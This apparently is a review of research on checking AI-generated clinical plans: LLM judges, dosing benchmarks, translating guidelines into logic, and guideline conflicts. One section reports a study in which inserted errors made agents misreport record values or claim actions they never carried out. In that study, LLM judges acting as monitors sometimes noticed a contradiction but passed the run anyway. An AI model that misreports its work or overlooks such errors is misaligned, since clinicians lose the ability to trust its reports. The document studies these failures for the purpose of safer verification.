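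A verifier that uses a language model as the judge relies on the model to detect when a fact is missing. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can I Take Another Dose?* with DoseBench, 230 questions, mostly from Reddit, about the painkillers acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen. Two annotators used the dosing rules on US product labels to answer "yes" to 74 questions and "no" to 114. The other 42 lacked a necessary fact or needed clinical judgement. For example, one person asked about taking another 500 mg of paracetamol but didn't say when they had taken the first.

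Eight models answered every question five times under each of four prompts. One prompt supplied the dosing rules, and another included a checklist for checking doses, timing and missing information. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Forbidden doses approved | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| With dosing rules | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
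| With checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| With both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

Supplying the rules made all eight models more accurate, but six of them became worse at recognising unanswerable questions, possibly because a page of rules makes a question look answerable. GPT-5.4 mini's recognition rate fell from 69.0% to 33.3%. Retrieval-based verifiers always put rules in the prompt, so finding the right rule could make the judge less likely to detect that a patient's eGFR is missing.

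With the checklist, by contrast, all eight models recognised more of the unanswerable questions and approved fewer forbidden doses, but some became far too cautious. GPT-5.4 mini approved no forbidden doses, but only 30.9% of its answers were correct, which is worse than answering "yes" every time.

Fixed rules could avoid this trade-off if a program could reliably extract the facts. Kousar and colleagues tried a simple program that searched each question for the drug, dose and time. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and answered about a third of those correctly. A verifier would do better to have a language model fill in a form with a space for each fact the rule needs, and let a program check for blanks.

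### Do models use the patient's details?

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models use the patient facts they receive. It has 5,001 invented prescriptions for 87 common drugs, each with 20 patient details such as age, allergies, kidney function and current drugs. Claude wrote the cases from drug reference texts, and five medical students reviewed about a tenth of them. Around half of the safe cases look risky, such as a patient with mild kidney damage whose dose is still appropriate. The test set contains 729 prescriptions for 11 drugs that don't appear in the training data.

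Khosravi and colleagues deleted the patient profile when testing four models without special training, and accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. They conclude that such models make little use of patient profiles.

The models may have been getting the same facts from a short description of the case, which apparently was still in the prompt and can contain the decisive fact. For example, one description mentions that a 72-year-old man on warfarin also takes aspirin. When the researchers removed every reference to the patient, the accuracy of two of the models fell from nearly 80% to between 68% and 69%.

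The researchers then trained 12 models on the benchmark. Their most reliable method was to train a model to write down the evidence for each of 17 kinds of risk before deciding whether to flag it. This reduced false alarms from 24.6% to 17.1% of safe prescriptions for one small model, Qwen3 4B. Giving the model a ready-made version of the same analysis didn't help.

The best trained models still missed 2% to 4% of the unsafe prescriptions and flagged 7% to 12% of the safe ones. They also depended on the patient profile much more than the untrained models did. Deleting it raised the false alarm rate of a trained Qwen3 8B from 9.7% to 29.8%, though the model still caught about 98% of unsafe prescriptions. Flagging a plan when facts are missing is safer than passing it, but the flag doesn't identify which fact the clinician should look up.

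The trained models did far worse on real patients. The researchers built three sets of cases from reports of drug side effects, a US health survey and hospital records, and used fixed rules to label each prescription safe or unsafe. The trained models flagged 71% to 98% of the safe prescriptions. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the labels are rough, but a hospital could not use a verifier that flags most of its acceptable prescriptions.

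Training made the problem worse for Qwen3 4B, which flagged 38% to 59% of the safe prescriptions before training and 71% to 96% afterwards. Khosravi and colleagues suggest that the invented profiles were too simple, so the models learned to treat extra detail as a sign of danger.

### Reading a number and comparing it

Many contraindications depend on a number, and language models find one number in a record more easily than they compare several. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ClinicNumRobBench, from the vital signs of 200 emergency patients, each with between one and 50 sets of readings. Some of its 1,624 questions require finding a single value, such as the heart rate at a given time. Others require comparing readings to find when one first crossed a threshold, or when it was highest or lowest.

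The researchers presented the same readings both as structured data and in the style of doctors' notes. The table shows results for five of the 17 models.

| Model | Single value, structured | Single value, notes | Comparison, structured | Comparison, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98.8% | 86.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 96.3% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 96.3% | 93.7% | 79.4% |
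| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 92.1% | 63.5% | 40.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 97.5% | 90.8% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Nearly all the models had the most trouble finding the first time a reading fell below a threshold. Abbreviations and missing units, both common in real notes, also caused errors in questions about counting readings. Some of the small drops for single values may come from errors in the benchmark, because 4 of the 100 note-style records the researchers checked were incorrect.

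MedGemma 4B is Gemma 3 4B with further medical training, so its results are a reason not to assume that a medical model will be better with clinical numbers. Its near-zero scores on comparisons may be partly due to badly formatted answers, since the date and time had to match exactly.

These comparisons are harder than deciding whether 25 is below 30, and none of them involves kidney function. But the verifier may have to find the latest eGFR result among years of them in a real record. The FDA's advice for patients already taking metformin also depends on whether their eGFR has fallen below 45. Nguyen and colleagues' results support having the model copy each reading with its date and unit, then using ordinary code to find the latest value and compare it with the threshold. A pharmacist can spot miscopied numbers by checking the copy against the record.

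### Checking an agent's work against the record

A verifier is more likely to catch a misread or missing fact if it can see how the plan's author used the record. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested this with AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. Most of the tasks came from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks written by physicians.

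The study began with 193 correct runs, of which agents had produced 137 and the other 56 were scripted. Ghafouri made copies and inserted one error into each, for a total of 416 altered runs. Six open models then judged the original and altered runs separately. Their score was

discrimination = share of altered runs flagged − share of matching originals flagged

A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. The table shows how the average score changed as the judges saw more of each run. It separates errors that changed the agent's final answer from those that didn't.

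| What the judges saw | Final answer unchanged | Final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Record system's responses as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they couldn't distinguish altered runs from correct ones, and they flagged more than half of the correct runs. When they saw the full run, their overall score was 0.75. The largest improvement after the first step came from adding the record system's responses, which let the judges compare the agent's statements with the data. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve the overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported values by 0.18.

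Like a judge that sees only the final answer, a verifier that sees only a finished treatment plan can't tell whether anyone looked up the eGFR before prescribing metformin. In 38 of the altered runs, the agent placed an order without a required laboratory check. MedAgentBench's grader accepted all 38, but a majority of the judges flagged 95% of them when they could see the full run.

Ghafouri also wrote a rule-based checker with access to the full record. It checks, for example, that an order is for the right patient, that the dose is correct and that the agent's reported values match the data. The table shows the share of errors that the checker and a majority of the judges caught.

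| Inserted error | Runs | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order decision that conflicts with a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but not carried out | 60 | 100% | 90% |
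| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The judges were weakest on misreported values, even though they had the correct values. Ghafouri reviewed 40 of the explanations that judges gave for passing altered runs. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. A developer could fix this by asking the judge only whether the values match and using a fixed rule to flag mismatches.

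MedGemma 27B missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Combining all six judges raised the score only slightly, from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

Together, the checker and the judges' majority verdict caught 97% of the errors. For every type of error except misreported values, either the checker or the majority caught every case, so the 3% missed must all be misreported values, and they make up about a fifth of that type.

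The 97% has no matching false-alarm rate because Ghafouri used the same checker to select the correct runs, so it couldn't flag any of them. The judges could flag correct runs, and if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's flags would be right. Ghafouri also chose both the error types and the checker's rules, so the checker may do worse on errors that nobody anticipated. There is even less evidence on prescribing, because 32 of the 34 correct runs with a medication order were scripted rather than produced by an agent.

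## Does a guideline keep its meaning when it is translated into logic?

A solver can evaluate a formula correctly and still be wrong about the guideline if the formula misstates it. In Xie and Du's audit, about a fifth of the machine-written rules didn't match the original text.

The harm from mistranslating a guideline depends on whether the resulting formula forbids too much or too little. The table shows three ways to mistranslate the FDA's advice on metformin.

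| Mistake | Advice | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | No metformin if the eGFR is below 30 | No metformin | False alarms for everyone at 30 or above |
| Reversed inequality | No metformin if the eGFR is below 30 | No metformin if the eGFR is above 30 | Misses below 30, false alarms above it |
| "Avoid" becomes "forbid" | Avoid starting metformin between 30 and 45 | Never start metformin between 30 and 45 | False alarms when a doctor has a good reason to start it |

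A hospital would probably notice the reversed inequality within a day because it flags nearly every metformin plan. A formula that forbids slightly too little can go unnoticed for years, because nobody sees that an alert is missing. For example, if the translation added a condition that limited the ban to patients with type 2 diabetes, the formula would still catch the plan for the woman with an eGFR of 25, but it would miss a patient with failing kidneys who takes metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome.

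A formula can also be wrong because of what its symbols stand for. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that a formula is faithful only relative to a stated vocabulary. The rule "no metformin below an eGFR of 30" is correct if "metformin" means taking the drug, but if it means starting the drug, the same formula lets a patient already taking it continue at an eGFR of 25. If the vocabulary has only one symbol for both, no formula can express the FDA's separate advice on starting and continuing.

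### NICE guidelines as logic programs

*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, published in August 2026, provides the most direct evidence on guidelines from a single country's health service. In it, Claude Opus 4.5 translated NICE's advice on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer into answer set programs, which are lists of rules like this one.

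```
offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :-
    have("pancreatic abnormalities"), not have("jaundice").
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", so under this rule a patient is offered a particular CT scan if they have pancreatic abnormalities and no jaundice. A prohibition has nothing before the symbol, and it means that the conditions after it can't all be true at once.

The model listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, such as "have" and "offer", and finally wrote rules from those terms and relations. Each prompt contained six worked examples, all based on the pancreatic cancer guidelines. Without examples, the model didn't produce valid programs.

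The result was 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians independently compared every rule with the guideline text, using a plain-English version of the rule to help. They agreed fairly well (kappa of 0.72). They judged most of the pancreatic cancer translations correct, but only about 55% of those for lung cancer. Writing the lung cancer rules in a single step did about as well (58%).

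Most of the errors were omissions, and the model rarely invented content. It sometimes dropped the word "urgent", so a plan that scheduled the scan for three months later would pass. It also failed to treat draining the bile duct as a separate action in the advice to do a CT scan before drainage, so the order of the two was lost.

Two of the six worked examples contain errors. One turns "aged 60 and over" into an age above 60, which leaves out people who are exactly 60. The other omits the purpose from advice not to use endoscopic ultrasound "to detect pancreatic cancer" in people with hereditary pancreatitis, so the rule forbids the scan in these patients for any reason.

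The researchers then ran the pancreatic cancer program on 20 patient descriptions. It gave 59 of the 77 expected recommendations and seven it shouldn't have. They attribute most of the errors to the extracted patient facts, not the rules. But seven of the 18 missing recommendations were the same one, which the program missed for every patient who should have received it. A failure that consistent may mean the rule and the patient facts used different words for the same thing. The 20 patients also triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the test couldn't reveal mistakes in the rest.

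### Translating the formula back into prose

Having clinicians read every rule is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic checks. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested one on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law.

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
2. Without seeing the rule, the model describes the formula in ordinary English.
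3. It translates that description into a second formula.
4. Z3 searches for a case on which the two formulas disagree. If there is none, the rule passes.

When a rule fails, a model decides which translation went wrong, and the system redoes the work from that point, up to three times.

| Rules and model | Passed at first | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
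| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 usually attributed failures to the first translation, regardless of their actual cause. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures instead, the final pass rates rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

A pass does not guarantee that the first formula matches the original rule, because steps 2 to 4 never use that rule. Suppose the first formula reverses the rule and reads "no metformin if the eGFR is above 30". An accurate description of it will also say "above 30", and an accurate second formula will match the first, so the reversed rule will pass. More accurate translation in steps 2 and 3 makes such an error more likely to pass. The check can still catch a mistake in step 1 by luck, for instance if the model's medical training data leads it to write "below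 30" in the description. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses an error repeated in both formulas.

One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. The formulas that passed were more often faithful, but most of the failures were false alarms, and the sample contained no seriously wrong formulas for the check to catch.

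The description from step 2 may be more useful to a person, because a clinician who reads "above 30" next to the original "below 30" will see the mistake immediately.

### Translating the same rule several times

Another option is to translate the original text several times. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, did this with VERIMED, a system for checking medical device requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, and Z3 compared the versions.

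For 12 of the requirements (18.8%), the five attempts produced formulas with different meanings, about four per requirement on average. One cause was overlapping ranges. The requirements set one limit for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. The FDA's "between 30 and 45" has the same problem at 45.

Z3 finds a specific case on which two versions disagree, and the model uses it to reword the requirement. After rewording, all five versions of every requirement agreed. Their agreement shows that the new wording is clear, but not that it has the intended meaning. The versions would still agree if the model had settled the question about 45 the wrong way, so a clinician should choose the reading.

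VERIMED also ran a round-trip check, and all 64 requirements passed at the first attempt. For a second device, a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, 135 of 144 requirements passed at the first attempt, and the other nine passed after one repair. These rates are much higher than those for Texas law, probably because device requirements tend to be short and precise.

Hall and Eiers also planted one fault, such as a changed limit, in each of the 64 dialysis requirements. Comparing the altered formulas with the earlier ones revealed 63 of the faults, but none of the faults made the requirements contradict each other. The full set was still consistent even when one requirement called for the opposite of the correct response to dialysis fluid that was too cold. A hospital therefore can't rely on a consistency check to find mistranslated rules, and when it translates a guideline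 for the first time, it has no earlier formulas to compare against.

The audit also raised a problem that could easily occur in guidelines. One requirement calls for an alarm if the pressure in the line returning blood to the patient falls below a limit. Under another, the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If the second requirement is read as a fact, the alarm can never be needed. A guideline target such as "keep blood pressure below 130" could cause similar trouble. If a formula treats the target as a fact about every patient, a reading of 150 contradicts the rules, and the solver will reject any plan for that patient.

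### Comparing the formula with a grammar

Round trips and repeated translations compare one model-written formula with another. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) instead compares a model-written formula with readings derived from a hand-built grammar of English.

The grammar can give a sentence several readings. "Every student saw a teacher" could mean that all the students saw the same teacher or that each saw a possibly different one. A program turns each reading into a formula, and Z3 tests whether any of them is equivalent to the language model's translation. If one matches, FOL-Proof certifies the translation. If it checks all the readings it can handle and none matches, it rejects it. It abstains if the search is incomplete, if it can't interpret the sentence or if Z3 can't decide.

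FOL-Proof was right on all 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, half of which had a planted error. The best language model judge was right on 74.4%, but all the judges were small models, and stronger ones would probably narrow the gap. FOL-Proof was also at least 99.7% accurate on translations that language models had written for four benchmarks.

Some of its few errors came from readings that the grammar allows but people rarely intend. It accepted "no A is B" as a translation of sentences like "some A is not B". In medical text, this mistake could turn "some patients do not tolerate metformin" into "no patient tolerates metformin".

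The tradeoff for this accuracy is that FOL-Proof often abstains. In one test, a reasoning program answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every statement involved. All its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions in three benchmarks.

Guidelines would be harder still, because FOL-Proof's supported English excludes words such as "should" and "may", and its logic has no arithmetic. FOL-Proof would probably abstain on "patients with an eGFR below 30 should not take metformin", which is safe but doesn't help anyone check the translation.

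### Choosing which way to be wrong

In *Safe Autoformalization* (Amazon Web Services, 2026), Acar and Goldweber accept that a formula may not match the text exactly and try to control whether it errs by being too strict or too loose. They call a formula *sufficient* if obeying it guarantees obeying the original rule, and *necessary* if obeying the original rule guarantees obeying the formula. The table applies both terms to the rule against metformin at an eGFR below 30.

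| Formula | Sufficient | Necessary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metformin if the eGFR is below 45 | Yes | No | False alarms from 30 up to 45 |
| No metformin if the eGFR is below 30 | Yes | Yes | None |
| No metformin if the eGFR is below 30 and the patient has type 2 diabetes | No | Yes | Misses below 30 in patients without type 2 diabetes |

Checking plans against a sufficient formula catches every violation of the rule, while checking them against a necessary formula produces no false alarms. If a developer had only these two formulas, the verifier could pass plans that satisfy the sufficient one, flag plans that break the necessary one, and send the rest to a clinician. A metformin plan for a patient with an eGFR of 38 would need this review.

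A language model writes several candidates for a sufficient formula, and a solver arranges them from stricter to looser in an *entailment graph*. The search starts with the strictest candidates and moves to a looser one only if the additional plans allowed by the looser formula would also obey the original rule.

- Moving from "below 45" to "below 30" newly allows metformin at an eGFR from 30 up to 45. The rule permits this, so the search moves on.
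- Adding "and the patient has type 2 diabetes" newly allows metformin below 30 for patients without that disease. The rule forbids this, so the search stops at the correct formula.

The solver finds which plans become allowed, but a language model checks whether the original text permits them. If the model wrongly rejects a plan, the formula stays too strict and causes false alarms. Wrongly accepting one makes the formula too loose, so the test misses contradictions.

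Acar and Goldweber give a computer-checked proof that the chosen formula is sufficient if the model's yes answers are always correct. But no proof can establish that they always are. The guarantee therefore depends on a language model's judgement of what a text entails, which supporters of solvers wanted to avoid.

The narrower questions seem to help. Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 security rules for Amazon's cloud services, and the candidate formulas differed in meaning for 20 of them. An expert found the formula the method chose sufficient in all 20 cases. Picking the most common candidate gave a formula that was too loose in five cases. Asking the same model whether each candidate was sufficient as a whole also gave a loose formula in five, and in another six the model rejected every candidate. They also used a solver to check 30 of the model's "yes" answers in the graph search.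 The solver confirmed 22, found one wrong and couldn't decide seven.

In a larger test of 152 rules, a language model flagged 13 of the chosen formulas as suspicious, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In three cases the model had wrongly accepted a looser formula, and in the other ten none of the candidates was sufficient. The paper counts those ten as abstentions and reports that at least 98% of the choices were safe. But the program didn't recognise the ten cases itself, and nobody inspected the unflagged choices, so 98% is better read as an upper limit.

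The ten cases point to a gap in the program, which assumes that the strictest candidates are sufficient without querying the model. This could matter for the reversed metformin rule, because "no metformin above 30" is neither stricter nor looser than "no metformin below 30". The search could therefore start from both and keep the wrong one. The full method checks the starting formulas, and a medical version would need to do the same.

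### From laws and device requirements to clinical prose

The pass rates from Texas law and dialysis machines are weak evidence of how often a translated guideline would be correct, but the same kinds of failure are likely to occur with guidelines. Amrollahi and colleagues found 26 legal rules that none of their repair methods could fix. The common causes were missing vocabulary, nested conditions, exceptions and thresholds that depend on another fact. The FDA's threshold of 45 is an example of the last, because the advice depends on whether the patient already takes metformin.

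Several of these checks could miss lost context, the most common error in Xie and Du's audit. If the developer supplies a recommendation without the section heading that limits it to people with type 2 diabetes, every translation will omit that condition. The round-trip formulas will match, and so will five separate translations. A grammar would not catch the error either, because the formula is faithful to the sentence supplied. Supplying the headings and definitions with each recommendation would remove this cause of consistent misreading.

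These studies also provide little evidence about whether the checks would detect "avoid" turning into "forbid". Laws and device requirements mostly state firm obligations, while clinical guidelines grade the strength of their recommendations. If the vocabulary has a symbol for "forbid" but none for "avoid", both formulas in a round trip will use "forbid" and the mistranslated rule will pass.

Clinicians can make a consistent misreading easier to catch by writing down the correct results for a set of test patients in advance. For metformin, these could include patients with an eGFR of 29, 30, 38, 45 and 60, some starting the drug and some already taking it. The reversed inequality would fail on the patient with an eGFR of 29. Z3 can find more test patients for whom two candidate formulas give different results, but a clinician has to supply the correct result for each.

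## What if guidelines conflict or do not fit the patient?

Guideline panels mostly write for patients with one disease, and they expect doctors to use their judgement when the advice doesn't suit a patient. The checks described so far treat a broken rule as a mistake, so a verifier can find the right rule, translate it faithfully and read the record correctly, and still flag a plan that a good doctor would defend.

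Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, counted how often the advice in 12 NICE guidelines conflicts. A GP and two pharmacists used the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines, to check the drugs recommended for three conditions against 11 other common conditions and the drugs NICE recommends for those.

| Guideline | Clashes between a drug and another disease | Of these, with chronic kidney disease | Potentially serious clashes between two drugs |
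|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 32 | 27 | 133 |
| Depression | 6 | 6 | 89 |
| Heart failure | 10 | 10 | 111 |

The guidelines mentioned very few of these drug pairs. The heart failure guideline discussed none of its 111, and the diabetes guideline discussed two of its 133.

The counts somewhat overstate the problem. "Potentially serious" refers to the severity of the harm, not its likelihood, and some of the pairs would rarely occur in the same patient. About half of the conflicts with kidney disease require only a different dose. The guidelines date from 2006 to 2011, so the exact numbers are out of date.

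Guidelines on the same subject disagree too. Xie and Du cite an analysis of guidelines on preventing heart disease and strokes, in which only 44 of 124 groups of recommendations were consistent.

### When every plan breaks a rule

An earlier example was a man with type 2 diabetes, kidney disease and blood pressure low enough to make him dizzy. One rule requires an SGLT2 inhibitor and another forbids it, so every plan breaks one of them. Z3 would reject even a plan that only books a blood test, because the rules already conflict for this patient. The developer could remove the conflict by loading only the prohibitions, but the verifier could then never detect that a patient isn't getting a drug he needs.

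In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. If diabetes and kidney disease imply that the patient should take the drug, they still imply it after the doctor learns that the patient is dizzy. But doctors treat most recommendations as defeasible, meaning that they hold unless something overrides them.

Some logic programs can express this. Chen, Marple and colleagues (2016), in *A Physician Advisory System for Chronic Heart Failure Management*, wrote the 60 or so rules of a US heart failure guideline as an answer set program. Many of them follow this pattern, simplified here:

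```
recommend(beta_blocker) :-
    weak_heart, not contraindicated(beta_blocker).
```

The last condition holds unless the program can prove a contraindication. Adding a contraindication to the record therefore withdraws the recommendation without anyone editing the rule. Exceptions can also depend on each other. A patient who retains fluid should have a beta blocker only together with a diuretic, so if diuretics are contraindicated, the program stops recommending the beta blocker too. The first version took about two months to write, and the team had tested it only in-house.

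The drawback, as with a missing eGFR, is that the program treats an unrecorded contraindication as absent.

A verifier needs to allow exceptions to guidelines when it judges plans as well as when it recommends drugs. *Improving Adherence to Heart Failure Management Guidelines via Abductive Reasoning* (2017) describes a method that compares a patient's treatment with a guideline and accepts departures that basic medical knowledge can justify.

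### Which rule should win?

The phrase "unless contraindicated" works when a rule's writers foresaw the exception. But when two separate guidelines conflict, the program needs a way to rank them. The four obvious ways don't all give the same answer for the dizzy man.

| Which rule wins | Decision | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The more specific one | None | Neither rule's patients are a subset of the other's |
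| The newer one | Depends on which guideline came out last | The newer panel may not have considered low blood pressure |
| The one with stronger evidence | Give the drug | Trials measure benefits better than harms |
| The one that prevents the greater harm | Probably withhold the drug | Someone has to weigh a fall this month against kidney failure years from now |

Preferring the more specific rule works well when one rule is an exception to another. "No metformin below an eGFR of 30" should override "metformin for type 2 diabetes" because it covers a subset of the same patients. But this approach can't settle conflicts between rules whose patient groups only partly overlap, which were by far the most common kind in Xie and Du's study. It also requires guidelines to state clearly whom they cover. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*,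 a review of 2,500 Canadian recommendations, found that over half lacked information on the patients' demographics, the expected health outcomes or both.

Ranking by evidence would tend to favour giving drugs, although it sounds the most scientific. Large randomised trials support SGLT2 inhibitors for protecting the kidneys, for example, but Dumbreck and colleagues point out that trials are poorly suited to estimating harm, because real patients tend to be older and frailer than the participants and to take more drugs. Ranking by harm would instead tend to favour withholding drugs.

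The best plan for this man may be to reduce another drug that lowers his blood pressure and start the SGLT2 inhibitor once he is no longer dizzy, but none of the four rankings would produce that plan.

Another approach takes the patient into account. Čyras and Oliveira (2019), in *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation*, give each recommendation a strength from −1 ("must not") to 1 ("must") and assume that it applies unless there is a reason against it. The program first uses the patient's condition, then the patient's preferences between treatments, then the clinician's priorities among goals.

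In Čyras and Oliveira's example, one guideline recommends an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as aspirin, and another advises against aspirin because it can make the stomach bleed. The program recommends aspirin if it is the only option and the patient wants it, but not if the patient has no preference and the clinician cares most about preventing bleeding. They also suggest ibuprofen as a way around the conflict, but ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding too, and a program can avoid only the conflicts that somebody has entered.

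In *ROAD2H*, Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues (2023) built this kind of reasoning into a Serbian hospital's record system for patients with chronic lung disease. Some inhaled drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm, so for a patient with heart disease the system proposes an alternative plan with a different type of inhaler. Five lung specialists reviewed 20 simulated cases and agreed with one of the proposed plans 98% of the time. Agreement is more likely when the system offers several plans, but an alternative plan is more useful to a doctor than a warning alone.

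Asking a language model for the alternative can create new conflicts. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and Hochberg, 2025), some models did this by adding unnecessary drugs to the plans of patients with several diseases.

### A patient for whom every drug has a warning

Dumbreck and colleagues describe a 72-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. He has heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and an eGFR of 37, and he takes warfarin. Changing his diet hasn't controlled his blood sugar, so they consider three drugs.

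| Drug | Warning for this patient |
|---|---|
| Metformin | Use with caution: review the dose below an eGFR of 45, avoid below 30 |
| A sulphonylurea | Interacts with warfarin and can push blood sugar too low |
| Pioglitazone | Contraindicated in heart failure |

The doctor chose metformin, with close monitoring of the patient's kidneys. He also stopped amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that interacted with the patient's statin and might have been making his ankles swell.

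A verifier using the FDA's later advice on starting metformin would flag this plan, even though it follows the British guideline. It would not flag a plan that left his diabetes untreated unless it also checked for missing treatment. Newer drugs would give him more choice today, but the difficulty is common in patients with several diseases. The doctor is looking for the plan whose risks this patient is most willing to accept, even if that plan triggers warnings.

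### Whose guideline?

Doctors in different countries can follow conflicting advice and both be right. When someone may have had a stroke, US protocols favour a CT scan because it quickly rules out bleeding, while French ones favour an early MRI.

In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which a US guideline on brain or spine imaging disagreed with one from elsewhere, and asked three models which scan to order. GPT-o3, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large each followed the US advice in 27 of the 30 cases, even though DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French. When the questions were in French, they followed it in 24 to 26 cases.

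The researchers then named the guideline to use, and in another test also attached its full text. The table shows how often the answers followed that guideline.

| Model | US guideline, named | Other guideline, named | Other guideline, with full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 76.7% | 36.7% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.7% | 30.0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 30.0% | 80.0% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers chose the cases because the guidelines disagree, so the results don't show how often this would matter in practice. The results are still a good reason not to let a judge rely on its memory, since it could flag a French doctor's MRI as a mistake. Supplying the guideline text solves most of the problem, but better retrieval won't settle whose guidelines to supply, which is a policy decision the hospital must make.

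### Right about the rule, wrong about the patient

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) examined how a model applies standard advice to real patients, using the records of adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It read each patient's coded record, listed any problems with their drugs and proposed what to do. It had no access to guidelines or free-text notes. An experienced clinician then reviewed its answers for 277 patients, who were chosen to include many complex cases.

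| What the model had to do | Patients |
|---|---|
| Flag patients who had a problem | 206 of 206 (100%) |
| Leave alone patients who had none | 59 of 71 (83.1%) |
| Identify every problem correctly | 121 of the 206 |
| Also propose the right action | 71 of those 121 |
| Get everything right, including the 59 left alone | 130 of 277 (46.9%) |

The first two rows would make an impressive headline, but the model got everything right for fewer than half of the patients.

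Even the first two rows are probably too favourable, because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging each case. When the researchers ran the model again, it flagged a problem 37% of the time for patients it had not flagged at first. They estimate that a model this inconsistent should have agreed with the clinician about whether there was a problem for roughly 88% of patients. The actual figure was 95.7%, which suggests that the model's answers influenced the clinician.

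The researchers sorted 178 failures into five groups.

| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting despite uncertainty | 51 | Pausing a specialist's drug without consulting the specialist |
| Applying standard advice regardless of the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old |
| Misunderstanding how care works in the UK | 30 | Calling two tablets that make up one dose a duplicate |
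| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Stating that a heart drug contained an opioid |
| Choosing an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stopping a drug at once when the dose should come down gradually |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, so giving the model better reference material would not have prevented most of them.

The 80-year-old woman had heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and severe frailty. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker. The model recommended restarting all four, which might have been right for a younger, stronger patient with the same diseases. The clinician considered stopping them appropriate end-of-life care. The prompt included an instruction to take such care into account, but the coded records contained little about patients' goals.

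In another case, a 76-year-old woman with heart failure was taking verapamil, which is contraindicated in that condition. The model noticed this and recommended stopping the drug immediately. But she was also taking it to control the rate of an irregular heartbeat, so stopping it suddenly could have been dangerous. A contradiction test would have given the correct verdict here, but the obvious response to it would have been wrong. This was the only failure the reviewing clinician rated as potentially severe. About 92% of the failures would have caused mild harm or none.

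Fixed rules had a similar problem. The sample included 73 patients because they had met one of eight expert-validated rules for unsafe prescribing. The clinician agreed that 51 of them needed a change for that reason, and disagreed about the other 22. The clinician agreed in all 15 cases involving two strict contraindications (verapamil or diltiazem in heart failure, and anti-inflammatory painkillers with a stomach ulcer), but in only 36 of the 58 cases under the other six rules.

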